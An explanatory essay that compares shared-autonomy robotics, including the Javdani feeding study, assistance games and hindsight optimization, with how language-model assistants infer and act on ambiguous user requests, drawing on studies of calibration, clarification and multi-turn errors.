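# What shared-autonomy robotics can teach language-model assistants about ambiguous requests

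## Shared autonomy and the assistant with an unclear request

In shared autonomy, a person's inputs and a machine's own decisions jointly control one system to achieve the person's goal. The term comes from robotics, and engineers have used the approach in assistive arms, powered wheelchairs and surgical equipment. The machine usually has to infer the person's goal while it is already helping. Assistants built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) have a similar problem when a request can mean several things. They can guess, ask, do something harmless in the meantime, or hand the job back.

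### A plate and a folder

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, put a plate with three bites of food in front of their participants and had them bring a fork, fixed to a robot arm, directly above the bite they wanted. The participants steered with a joystick. This is teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance, and it is tedious: the arm moves in six ways and the joystick in two, so people had to keep pressing a button to switch between three control modes. Under direct teleoperation all the movement came from the joystick. Under shared autonomy the robot added movements of its own. A camera had located the three bites, but the robot had to infer from the joystick which one the person was going for. (Participants did name their bite aloud, so that the researchers could score the trial.)

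Suppose someone types "clean up the report folder" to an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as editing files or sending messages. The folder holds nine drafts, some duplicates and a spreadsheet. The user may want the old drafts archived, the duplicates deleted, or everything sorted into subfolders. The request is ambiguous because it has several readings. It is also underspecified because, even on the first reading, it leaves out which drafts count as old. A text-only chat assistant would at worst give useless advice, whereas an agent can delete the wrong file. OpenAI (2025) used nearly the same case in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In that example, a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI advised working out which actions depend on assumptions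 about the user's intent, and asking where appropriate.

The plate and folder examples have the same structure. The person has a goal that the machine cannot observe. The machine can assign a probability to each possible goal, and this set of probabilities is called its belief. Whatever the person does next, whether pushing the joystick left or adding a sentence, is evidence that changes the belief. How good or bad each action is depends on the person's actual goal.

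Javdani and colleagues considered having people state their goals explicitly, for instance by voice, but decided against it. Many goals lie on a continuum (where exactly to set an object down, how large to cut a bite), and earlier studies suggested that forcing people to state their goals makes for poor collaboration. A language-model assistant's user, by contrast, has already put the request into words, but not clearly enough. Some newer robots accept both spoken and joystick commands. In *Assistron* (2026), people used the two together to rearrange objects into a layout the robot had not seen, so it had to keep inferring what they intended from both.

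### The problem in symbols

A Markov decision process is a model of acting step by step. The current situation and the action determine a cost and the odds of each next situation. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the situation is hidden, so the decision-maker has to act on probabilities. For shared autonomy the hidden part is the goal. The letters below are those of Javdani and colleagues, with the folder case added:

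- *x*, the state: the position of the arm; or the files in the folder and the conversation so far.
- *g*, the goal: one bite; or one reading of the request.
- *u*, the user's input: a push on the joystick; or a message.
- *a*, the assistant's action: a movement; or an answer, a question or a tool call.
- *C*(*x*, *g*, *u*, *a*), the cost of a step, given the goal.
- *b*(*g*), the belief: the probability that *g* is the user's goal.

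After each input the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

new *b*(*g*) ∝ *b*(*g*) × *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*)

The last factor is the user model, the assistant's assumption about how a person with goal *g* would act or speak in situation *x*. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 40% probability to archiving drafts, 30% to deleting duplicates and 30% to making subfolders. The user adds, "I can never tell which version is the latest." If people with those three goals would write this with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, multiplying each initial probability by the matching figure and rescaling gives 57%, 34% and 9%. These numbers are invented, and getting realistic ones is a large part of the difficulty.

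The agent's choice should depend on how bad each mistake would be as well as on how likely each reading is. Suppose the probability that the user wants the files deleted had risen to 90%, and that wrongly deleting a file is fifty times as bad as wrongly moving it. Deleting then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and moving has one of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent should move the files even though deletion is the more likely reading. The full solution of a POMDP picks the action with the lowest expected loss over the whole remaining task. Exact solutions are infeasible for a real robot arm, so Javdani and colleagues approximated theirs by hindsight optimization, which treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next step.

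Their simple user model assumes that the person has one fixed goal, heads for it more or less efficiently, and takes no account of the robot's help. The less efficient a joystick push is for reaching a given bite, the stronger the evidence that the person wants a different one. Javdani and colleagues deliberately updated the robot's belief using only the joystick inputs. If they had used the arm's actual path, which the robot had partly steered, the robot would have become ever more confident in whatever goal it already favoured. An agent that treats its own earlier draft as evidence of what the user wants could probably reinforce its own guess in the same way.

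### When the person is a player too

Assuming that the user ignores the assistant is tolerable for joysticks but odd for messages, which people write so that the assistant will understand them. An assistance game is the two-player version of the problem, in which both players share an objective that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave it what is now its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and watch each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ (the goal *g* above). The human observes θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

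Their office-supplies example shows what the second player adds. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Let θ be 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who considers only their own step makes two paperclips. A robot with no other evidence infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less at the human's step, but if the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. So it can be better for the human to act a little inefficiently in order to be informative. Someone who writes "clean up the report folder, but Ana still needs the drafts" is likewise using extra words to inform the assistant.

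Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker, and that the robot's part in some optimal pair depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. The belief is therefore the right thing to track. However, the result assumes that the two players could coordinate perfectly before the human learned θ, and users and assistants have no such opportunity.

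Working systems solve a simpler version of the problem. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a "conversational assistance game" for language-model assistants in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The game's state includes the outside world and the conversation history, its goals are sentences in natural language, and it assigns penalties for reading a question, answering it and receiving the wrong action. They then fix a user model, which turns the game back into a POMDP. They acknowledge that this model has to be reasonably realistic for the assistant to help actual people.

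### How far the two cases match

The comparison between shared-autonomy robots and language-model assistants depends mostly on pairing parts of each that are supposed to play the same role, and some of these pairs match much better than others.

| Robot arm | Language-model assistant | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick input | Message | Loose. Pushes arrive continuously and each carries little information. A message arrives whole, and its writer expects interpretation. |
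| Object on the plate | Reading of the request | Loose. A camera can count the objects. Nobody can list all the readings. |
| Belief over objects | Belief over readings | Close. The same rule updates both, though the probabilities for readings are rougher. |
| Cost in time and effort | Cost in time, attention and damage | Close in form. The sizes are harder to set for language. |
| Arm movement | Answer or tool call | Loose. The arm moves in small steps that the user can interrupt. A tool call may be over before the user sees it. |
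| Taking over the joystick | Correcting the assistant | Close, as long as the user can still undo the step. |
| Blending two commands | Dividing decisions between user and agent | Loose. Most choices about files have no midpoint. |

The last row concerns arbitration, the rule that decides how much of the final action comes from the user and how much from the machine. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review of the field by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), gives the common formula as a weighted sum: final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command, with α between 0 and 1. An equal blend of a push to the left and a push forward is a diagonal push, which may suit everybody, but "delete" and "archive" can't be blended this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the user leaves every action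 in the outside world to the agent.

The pairing of objects with readings would be the weakest if robots still worked only with short lists of goals. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, point out that most shared-autonomy systems do assume a fixed set of goals, but that the goals in a kitchen aren't fixed. Once the gripper holds a sponge, cleaning the plate is a likely next goal, and putting the sponge in the microwave is a possible but silly one. Their robot uses a language model to propose candidate goals as the scene changes, and joystick inputs then raise or lower the probability of each. If the person's movements fit none of the candidates, the robot gives back full control. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues arrived at almost the same design for text, with a language model that proposes possible intents and weights them against the conversation. On this row the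 two fields are converging because neither can list the goals in advance.

### Where the ideas came from

Roughly speaking, the theory in this literature started with office software and reached moving machines later, though the word "robot" can suggest the opposite order.

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. (In a mixed-initiative interface, user and software can each take the next step.) LookOut estimated from the text of an email the probability that its reader wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz derived the choice from expected utility. There are four outcomes, since the software acts or does not and the user wants the service or does not. Acting becomes the better choice when the probability that the user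 wants it exceeds

harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

If opening an unwanted calendar window does 1 unit of harm and opening a wanted one does 3 units of good, the assistant should open it when the probability that the user wants it is above 25%. If the harm rises to 27, as it might for a deletion, the threshold becomes 90%. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the guess is wrong and less good when it is right, so it is the best choice at intermediate probabilities. LookOut had one threshold between staying silent and asking and another between asking and acting, and users could set both. When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

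LookOut's central decision was about one service, which the user either wanted or did not. In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues' *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* modelled the case of many possible goals as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the goal of the person needing help. In a longer version with the same title, Fern and colleagues (2014) tested the model on a problem very close to that of the report folder. Their assistant had to guess which of 226 folders a computer user was heading for, offer three shortcuts, and revise them after each click. On 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, replayed with a simulated user, it needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request. An existing prediction tool needed 1.37, and earlier work had put the Windows default at 2.6. The gain over the existing tool is modest, and the simulated user always took a useful shortcut, which makes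 any assistant look better. In another experiment, a cooking game, they barred the assistant from pouring ingredients because pouring is irreversible, and that precaution still looks sensible.

Robotics adopted this formulation later. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the forerunner of the feeding study, cites research on software assistants by Fern and a colleague as a precedent. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the hidden-goal model as a special case of their game. They explained that the model differs because Fern and colleagues had made the person part of the environment, which leaves the person no reason to teach the assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which describes a building assistant trained for Minecraft, traces assistance games to the Fern and Hadfield-Menell papers and counts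 the 2015 robot arm among the small early examples.

So the mathematics is common property. What robotics has to offer a designer of language-model assistants is mostly experimental. Its researchers put people in front of working systems, had the same person try several ways of sharing control, and recorded how long the task took, how much the person had to do and whether the person felt in control. That evidence bears on a series of decisions, which for the agent with the report folder run roughly as follows:

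1. Which readings of the request are live, and how probable is each?
2. Is there anything useful to do before the right reading is known?
3. When is a question worth the interruption, and when should the agent just act?
4. What should it ask, and at what point in a long task?
5. How much control should stay with the user?
6. Where is a conversation so unlike a joystick that the robot findings stop applying?
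7. How can developers train an assistant to make these decisions, and test whether it makes them well?

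## Working out what the user might mean

To choose sensibly between acting and asking, an assistant needs some idea of which interpretations of a request are plausible and how probable each one is. A shared-autonomy robot gets this from the user's joystick input and its model of the user.

### From nudges to probabilities

Javdani and colleagues turned their assumption of a more or less efficient user into a formula. Every candidate goal has its own cost function, which adds up what each step costs a person who wants that goal. The probability of a sequence of inputs falls exponentially with its total cost:

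*p*(inputs | *g*) ∝ exp(−cost of those inputs for goal *g*)

The probability of a single push, given a goal, depends on how much effort the push wastes. The waste is the least effort needed to reach the goal when starting with that push, minus the least effort needed from the current position with any first push. Each unit of waste makes the push about 2.7 times less probable for someone with that goal. A clumsy push is therefore evidence against a goal but never rules it out.

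Javdani and colleagues wrote a simple cost function by hand, after noticing that people move fast when far from an object and slow down to line things up when close. Far from an object, every step costs the same, so the robot's belief shifts towards whichever objects the user's push makes progress towards. Close to an object, steps cost less, so lingering there raises the probability that it is the target. The researchers admitted that better cost functions surely exist, but this one let the robot update its belief and act 50 times a second.

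Bayes' rule then turns the inputs into a belief. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and a nudge of the joystick wastes 0.69 units more for a person who wants B than for one who wants A. Since exp(0.69) is about 2, the nudge favours A by 2 to 1. Each independent nudge of this kind doubles the odds, so three take them from 1:1 to 8:1 and raise the probability of A from 1/2 to 8/9. A single message as informative as one nudge raises it only to 2/3.

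A robot can work with weak evidence because more keeps arriving. A chat assistant may get only one message before it has to act. That message can be much stronger evidence than a nudge of a robot's controls. For example, "delete the duplicates" might favour one reading by 50 to 1. But when the message is vague, the assistant doesn't automatically get more evidence to make up for it.

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Fifty readings from a stick held to the left for a second are not 50 separate pieces of evidence, and a user who repeats a request in slightly different words adds very little new evidence. An assistant that treats each repetition as independent will become too confident.

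### Readings without a list

The robot's formula needs a list of goals and a way to calculate how inefficient an input is for each. Neither exists for the request "clean up the report folder". Nobody can measure how far those words are from the most efficient way of asking for old drafts to be archived.

A language model can assign a probability to any text, so one possible substitute is to estimate how probable the user's exact words would be if the user wanted the drafts archived. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rejected these probabilities as a score because typos and text length often shift them, though neither has much to do with meaning. Their system, REVOIR, instead has a language model propose readings and rate in words how consistent each one is with the conversation, then converts the ratings into weights. REVOIR goes on to compare the value of asking with that of acting. When the user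 writes again, the model can keep old readings, drop them or propose new ones.

The result is a small set of weighted readings that approximates a belief over everything the user might want. The main improvement over a fixed list is that new readings can be added. In the folder example, the remark "I can never tell which version is the latest" also fits a fourth reading, that the files need dates in their names. With a fixed list, the probability would have gone to the least bad of the original three, whereas a fresh round of proposals might include the right one.

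The weights are much rougher than a robot's, though. A consistency rating plays the same part in the calculation as the probability of the user's words given a goal, but it isn't that probability. If the model that proposes readings has a blind spot, the model that scores them may well share it.

An assistant can also measure how spread out the belief is with a single number, usually entropy, which is the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over all the readings. Entropy is zero when one reading has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. For the folder, the initial belief of 40%, 30% and 30% has an entropy of 1.09 (in units called nats), and the updated belief of 57%, 34% and 9% has an entropy of 0.90, so the remark about versions reduced the uncertainty only slightly. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses entropy in a method called IntentSim, which estimates it over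 simulated user intents. On question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, IntentSim was consistently better than existing uncertainty measures at identifying the cases where clarification would help.

Entropy is a limited guide to action because it doesn't measure whether the competing readings call for different actions or how bad a mistake would be.

### How far to trust the belief

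An assistant's belief about what the user wants is useful only if it is less certain when the assistant is likely to be wrong. Two studies from 2026 tested this by giving models a short list of things the user might want, which robots have but language-model assistants normally lack.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, used a game in which a person describes one of three grids of coloured squares and the listener has to pick it out. They put three models that handle both images and text in the listener's place. First they ran each model five times per description and took the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. In a second experiment they told the models to ask a question whenever they were uncertain. These are the results for roughly 500 rounds:

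| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Rounds with a question | First-experiment accuracy on those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |

People playing the same game got 92%. All three models were overconfident, the smallest one severely. GPT-5-mini did tend to ask questions where it needed help, since its accuracy had been much lower on the rounds where it later asked one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked nearly twice as often, but on these rounds its questions were unrelated to its mistakes. (On the full dataset they were modestly related, with 63% accuracy where it asked and 71% overall.) One of the researchers then answered all 116 of its questions. Only 42% had been relevant to the task, and after the answers its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74% while its confidence rose.

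Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley used a harder task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A person who can see a target pattern, but not the 24 similar-looking puzzle pieces, tells a model which piece to place. In recorded sessions, GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. The probability it gave to the piece it chose, read directly from its output, averaged 97%. When Poelitz and colleagues instead asked the model to spread its confidence over all the pieces, the chosen piece got 55% on average, close to its actual accuracy.

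Asking the model to state its belief brought its average confidence down to a realistic level but barely improved how well that confidence separated correct placements from wrong ones. An assistant needs that separation to decide which requests to query. The usual measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct placement got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The raw probabilities scored 0.644 and the stated belief 0.648.

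The replays of single turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggest where the ranking goes wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the share of wrong placements rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats (an even spread over 24 pieces would be 3.18). When they left the instructions alone and added look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the entropy hardly changed. The peak of the belief often moved from the right piece to a look-alike and stayed almost as tall, and the belief did not spread over the look-alikes.

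I expect the second kind of failure to be the dangerous one for an agent working on files. A model can notice that "Tidy things up" is vague, but "Delete the old draft" sounds precise, and the model has to check the folder to discover that two files fit the description.

The models also seldom responded to doubt by asking questions. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the image-based turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 was about twice as likely to ask on turns where the recorded placement had been wrong (22.3% against 11.1%), while the other two asked too rarely to show any pattern. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the two studies, is no longer at the frontier, and current models probably ask at different rates. But GPT-5.5 asked less often than GPT-5, which is a reason not to assume that each new model asks more readily than the last.

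Poelitz and colleagues also had 210 people judge recorded placements from the instructor's side, to test whether warnings from the model would help. With a precise description of the chosen piece but no warning, people accepted 57% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones. When the researchers used the answer key to add expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong placements, acceptance fell to 36% for wrong placements and only to 74% for right ones. When they used the model's own entropy to choose where to add doubt, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and 60% of the right ones. These warnings reduced acceptance of right placements more than wrong ones because, on the turns used in this study, the model's belief separated the two no better than chance.

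### Confirming its own guess

A robot can misjudge the user's goal if it relies on the wrong evidence, so Javdani and colleagues counted only the joystick inputs. Earlier systems estimated the goal from the arm's starting and current positions and ignored the inputs in between, a shortcut that works only if the person did all the steering.

Take the two goals again. One nudge from the user raises the probability of A to 2/3. The robot then makes two movements of its own towards A, each of which would have counted 2 to 1 if a person had made it. Judged by the arm's position, the probability of A is now 8/9, exactly as if the user had nudged three times. The robot moves further towards A, and so on. In symbols, the safe calculation multiplies only the probabilities of the user's inputs:

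*p*(inputs | *g*) = *p*(*u*₁ | *x*₁, *g*) × *p*(*u*₂ | *x*₂, *g*) × …

The robot's movements still appear in this formula, as part of the situation *x* in which the user made each push. They help to interpret the pushes but are not themselves evidence of what the user wants.

A chat assistant is exposed to the same loop because its earlier replies sit in the same transcript as the user's messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then gave the model at most one piece per turn. In one task, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and may not give the rate at which the snowballs melt until the last turn. Fifteen models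 scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Sending the same pieces in a single bulleted message gave 95% of the original score, so the splitting itself explained little of the drop. The researchers found that the models filled gaps with assumptions, offered full solutions too early and then relied on those solutions.

Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk only to 33%.

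This fits the robot's loop but doesn't prove it, because spreading a task over several turns changes more than one thing. A better test keeps the user's messages and removes the assistant's. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, did this with the arithmetic problems and recovered part of the lost accuracy. In 150 real conversations they also studied, a language-model judge found that earlier replies had contaminated 14% of GPT-5.2's new ones. Most often the model kept an earlier interpretation after the user had tried to change it. In one case a user switched data-analysis methods, and the model carried over a setting from the first method.

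*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) goes too far in claiming, as a general rule, that a model is on average less likely to be correct given the user's messages and its own replies than given the user's messages alone. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, with five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 of the piecemeal conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Because there had been more than twice as many successes as failures, the net gain was about 6 percentage points. Across all tasks, the average gain was 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a seventh of what the models had lost by getting the task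 in pieces. Replacing the replies clearly hurt results for one model, DeepSeek V3.2, and for code, where an earlier reply often contains work worth keeping.

Li and colleagues padded the replacements to the original length and it made no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from a shorter transcript. Some of the rescues and losses are probably noise, since repeated runs of the same edit did not always give the same result. And a real user who had got "Acknowledged" four times in a row would have written something else. Still, the self-confirmation effect looks real, though for most models it seems to be a minor reason they get lost.

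Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame the assistant's inaccurate model of the user. They argue that when a user adds a detail without objecting to the last answer, the assistant takes this as approval. That would be reasonable if people always complained about wrong answers, but Laban and colleagues' simulated user never complains and just supplies the next detail. Because the conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, a further message is a sign that the last answer was wrong. Whether the assistant should treat a message as evidence for or against its guess therefore depends on what it assumes about how people respond to wrong answers.

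I think this explains some failures better than the loop alone, and the two can easily work together. In this benchmark, the user has supplied everything by the last turn, and the bulleted version shows that models can use it. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed 75–100% of the gap on arithmetic in five smaller models by training each one to answer the piecemeal version as it would answer the complete one. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, used a similar method and raised one model's score on piecemeal arithmetic from 66% to 83%, with no loss on complete problems.

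### Which parts carry over

Bayes' rule also applies to language-model assistants, as does the instruction to count only the user's contributions as evidence. The robot formula suggests including the assistant's earlier replies in *x*, as part of the situation that gives the user's words their meaning. Deleting them all would be too crude, because a user who writes "the second one is not working" is referring to one of them. If the assistant has proposed archiving the drafts and the user replies "yes, but keep Ana's", the proposal is needed to understand the reply, but only the reply is evidence of what the user wants. REVOIR's equations make this distinction, but its scoring step may not, because the model that rates the readings is given the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies.

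The short list of goals doesn't carry over to language-model assistants, and I don't think the user model does either. Javdani and colleagues could use distance to measure reasonably well how wasteful a push was, and they could check the resulting behaviour with people at the controls. We have no comparable measure for a sentence, and the dispute over silence shows how much can depend on a single assumption about the writer.

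Robots are now losing these advantages as well. *Assistron* has no list of goals. A large pretrained model turns camera images and a spoken command into a range of likely movements, and the system treats the joystick input as a noisy measurement of the movement the person intended. Bayes' rule combines the two, and one setting controls how closely the system follows the joystick. But the pretrained model's interpretation of the command is built into the likely movements, and the system keeps no separate set of interpretations that anyone could inspect. If the interpretation is wrong, the person finds out by watching the arm and can push the joystick the other way.

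## Acting usefully before the goal is known

When the user added the remark about versions, the probability that they wanted old drafts archived rose to 57%. That is too low to justify moving anybody's files, but the agent can hedge in the meantime. Hedging here means taking an action that is useful under several possible goals, not wording an answer cautiously. There is good experimental evidence that it helps people who share control of a robot. Hedging is harder in language, where fewer actions suit two readings of a request and somebody has to think of them.

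### Waiting for one goal

Many shared-autonomy systems don't hedge. In a predict-then-act design, the machine gives help only once it has predicted one goal with enough confidence, and the person does all the work until then. Javdani and colleagues compared their own method with a system of this kind, which blended the user's movement with the robot's movement towards the predicted goal. How much the robot contributed depended on this measure of confidence:

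confidence = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*)

Here *d* is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target and *D* is the cut-off distance. If *D* were 20 cm, confidence would be zero at 25 cm, 0.25 at 15 cm and 0.5 at 10 cm. The robot therefore helps most when the person has already moved the hand most of the way to a target.

Chat assistants tend to have the opposite fault. They pick a reading and act on it at once. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests without telling them that the requests were ambiguous. A simulated user had one reading in mind and corrected wrong assumptions. The models, which their makers have since replaced, mostly tried to answer in the first turn.

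One of the test sets had 1,142 questions with a total of 3,649 readings, and each reading was the intended one in one conversation. A model that always answered immediately, with one valid reading per question, would therefore match the user's intention 31% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as that, completing 32% and 31% of the conversations, respectively, without a wrong assumption or a wasted question.

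Either way, the design assumes that an assistant needs a single goal before it can help.

### Averaging the costs

Javdani and colleagues' robot scores each possible movement against every goal:

*Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) = E_*g*[*Q_g*(*x*, *u*, *a*)]

- *Q_g*(*x*, *u*, *a*) is the remaining cost if the goal is *g*. It includes the cost of making movement *a* now, with the arm at *x* and the user pushing the joystick by *u*, and the cost of then finishing in the best way for *g*.
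- E_*g* is the average over the goals, with each goal weighted by its probability *b*(*g*). As Javdani and colleagues wrote it in their 2015 paper, it is a sum of *b*(*g*) × *Q_g*(*x*, *u*, *a*) over all the goals.
- *Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) is the resulting score of movement *a*, and the robot looks for the movement with the lowest score.

The approximation lies in the words "the best way for *g*". The formula assumes all uncertainty is about to vanish, so it gives each goal its own ideal plan from the next step onwards. The true remaining cost can't be lower than this estimate, which makes the estimate optimistic. The formula also sees no benefit in asking a question, because it assumes the uncertainty will vanish anyway.

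In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further and computed *Q_g* as if the user would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone. This made the calculation fast and independent of any guess about the user's future movements.

For a worked example, put the robot's hand at (0, 0) and two equally attractive objects at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Both are 3.16 units away. Let the cost be the distance still to travel, and compare two moves of one unit each:

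| Move | Distance saved if the left object is the goal | Distance saved if the right object is the goal | Average at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Towards the left object | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.862 |

Going straight ahead is better on average, even though it isn't the best move for either goal. If the left object has probability *p*, heading for it saves *p* + 0.725 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds the 0.926 saved by going straight only when *p* is above about 0.73. A predict-then-act robot with an 80% threshold would give no help until *p* passed 0.8, though going straight ahead would have saved almost as much distance as knowing the goal.

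The real robot has more than two moves to choose from. It goes in the direction that reduces expected cost fastest, which in this example is the average of the directions to the two objects, weighted by their probabilities. If the left object has a probability of 80% and lies 18 degrees left of straight ahead, the robot heads about 11 degrees left. The path bends as the probabilities change, and the robot never has to commit to one object.

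If the hand is instead at (0, 3), exactly between the objects, a step to the left brings it one unit closer to one object and takes it one unit further from the other. At 50:50 these effects cancel out, and a step forwards or backwards would take the hand away from both objects, so the robot adds nothing. At 80:20 the pull to the left is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength. In this position the robot's help grows with its confidence, much as in a blending system. How much an assistant can do under uncertainty therefore depends on the layout of the task as well as on its belief about the goal.

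### The feeding experiment

The plate with three bites of food tested this idea. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22, excluding one who had not understood the instructions. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, the hindsight method, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose a bite by itself. The researchers varied the order of the methods and identified them to participants only by number. They measured each attempt until the fork was directly above the bite. The robot then speared and served the food on its own.

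With the hindsight method, people got the bite they wanted more often than with direct teleoperation (*p* = 0.021) or blending (*p* = 0.0498, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). They also finished faster, switched control modes less often and moved the joystick less than with either (*p* < 0.001 for all). Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes. Full autonomy was faster still, but its success rate was no better, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they had wanted.

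Blending reduced joystick movement somewhat, but it was not significantly better than no assistance on success, time or mode switches. Its predictor's confidence was below the threshold for 69% of the execution time and took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach it, although there were only three bites to choose from. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start and was the same for every bite. The hindsight method did this immediately. Under blending the robot helped later, and one participant remarked that "most of the hard work was done by me". People ranked the hindsight method above blending, although they felt less in control with it.

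The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging instead of waiting, because the blending system measured its confidence by distance, whereas the hindsight method inferred the goal from the joystick inputs. A predict-then-act robot with a better predictor would probably have started helping sooner. But no predictor could have known which bite the person wanted before they gave any sign of it, and the fork needed turning from the start.

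Hedging also has a drawback, as another of the team's experiments showed. They had 28 people tie ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The person and the robot could not work on the same box at once, so the robot hedged by choosing a box that the person probably didn't want next. The hedging robot spent less time in collision with people and left them idle less than a robot that committed once it was 50% confident. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has committed to one goal can use a better-optimised motion plan.

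### Two answers have no midpoint

A robot can often hedge between goals by averaging the directions toward them, because distance changes smoothly and a direction halfway between two good ones is usually reasonable. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give an example where averaging is impossible. Someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", and the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The two database queries differ in where the brackets go, so no query lies halfway between them.

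Averaging actions is risky even for robots. If a person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, averaging the two commands sends the robot straight into the post. Javdani and colleagues criticise blending because it combines two independent decisions without evaluating the resulting movement.

The hindsight formula scores each complete action under every goal and averages the costs, so the winner may be an action that nobody would choose if the goal were known. This doesn't require a midpoint between actions, so it carries over to language as long as the candidates include a response that suits more than one reading. For the film request, one such response lists every horror film, plus the thrillers with a 20M budget, and shows the budgets in their own column. A user who meant the limit to apply to both genres can then cross out the horror films that don't meet it.

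A robot arm finds actions that help with several possible goals by following the slope of a cost function. An assistant has to come up with them itself, as with the extra column, and sometimes none exists.

### Covering several readings

The most obvious way to hedge is to answer more than one reading of a request. Saparina and Lapata trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to list up to five readings, with an answer for each. Training rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and for avoiding superfluous ones when it was clear. On ambiguous database requests, it found every valid answer 74% of the time. A model almost sixty times larger, which they only instructed to do the same, did so 18% of the time.

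The training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop. For unambiguous questions about a passage of text, only 41% of its answers matched the correct one. The model often listed alternatives that nobody needed. Saparina and Lapata prefer this to silently choosing a wrong reading when safety is at stake, which seems right, but in everyday use it means a lot of extra text.

Little is known about how people rate such answers. In Saparina and Lapata's human evaluation, annotators judged whether each reading matched the answer next to it, and it did about nine times out of ten. They did not say whether they would have preferred a single answer or a clarifying question. A preference study would also have to vary the setting, since a list of three readings that is easy to skim on a large screen could be tiresome to hear read aloud on a phone.

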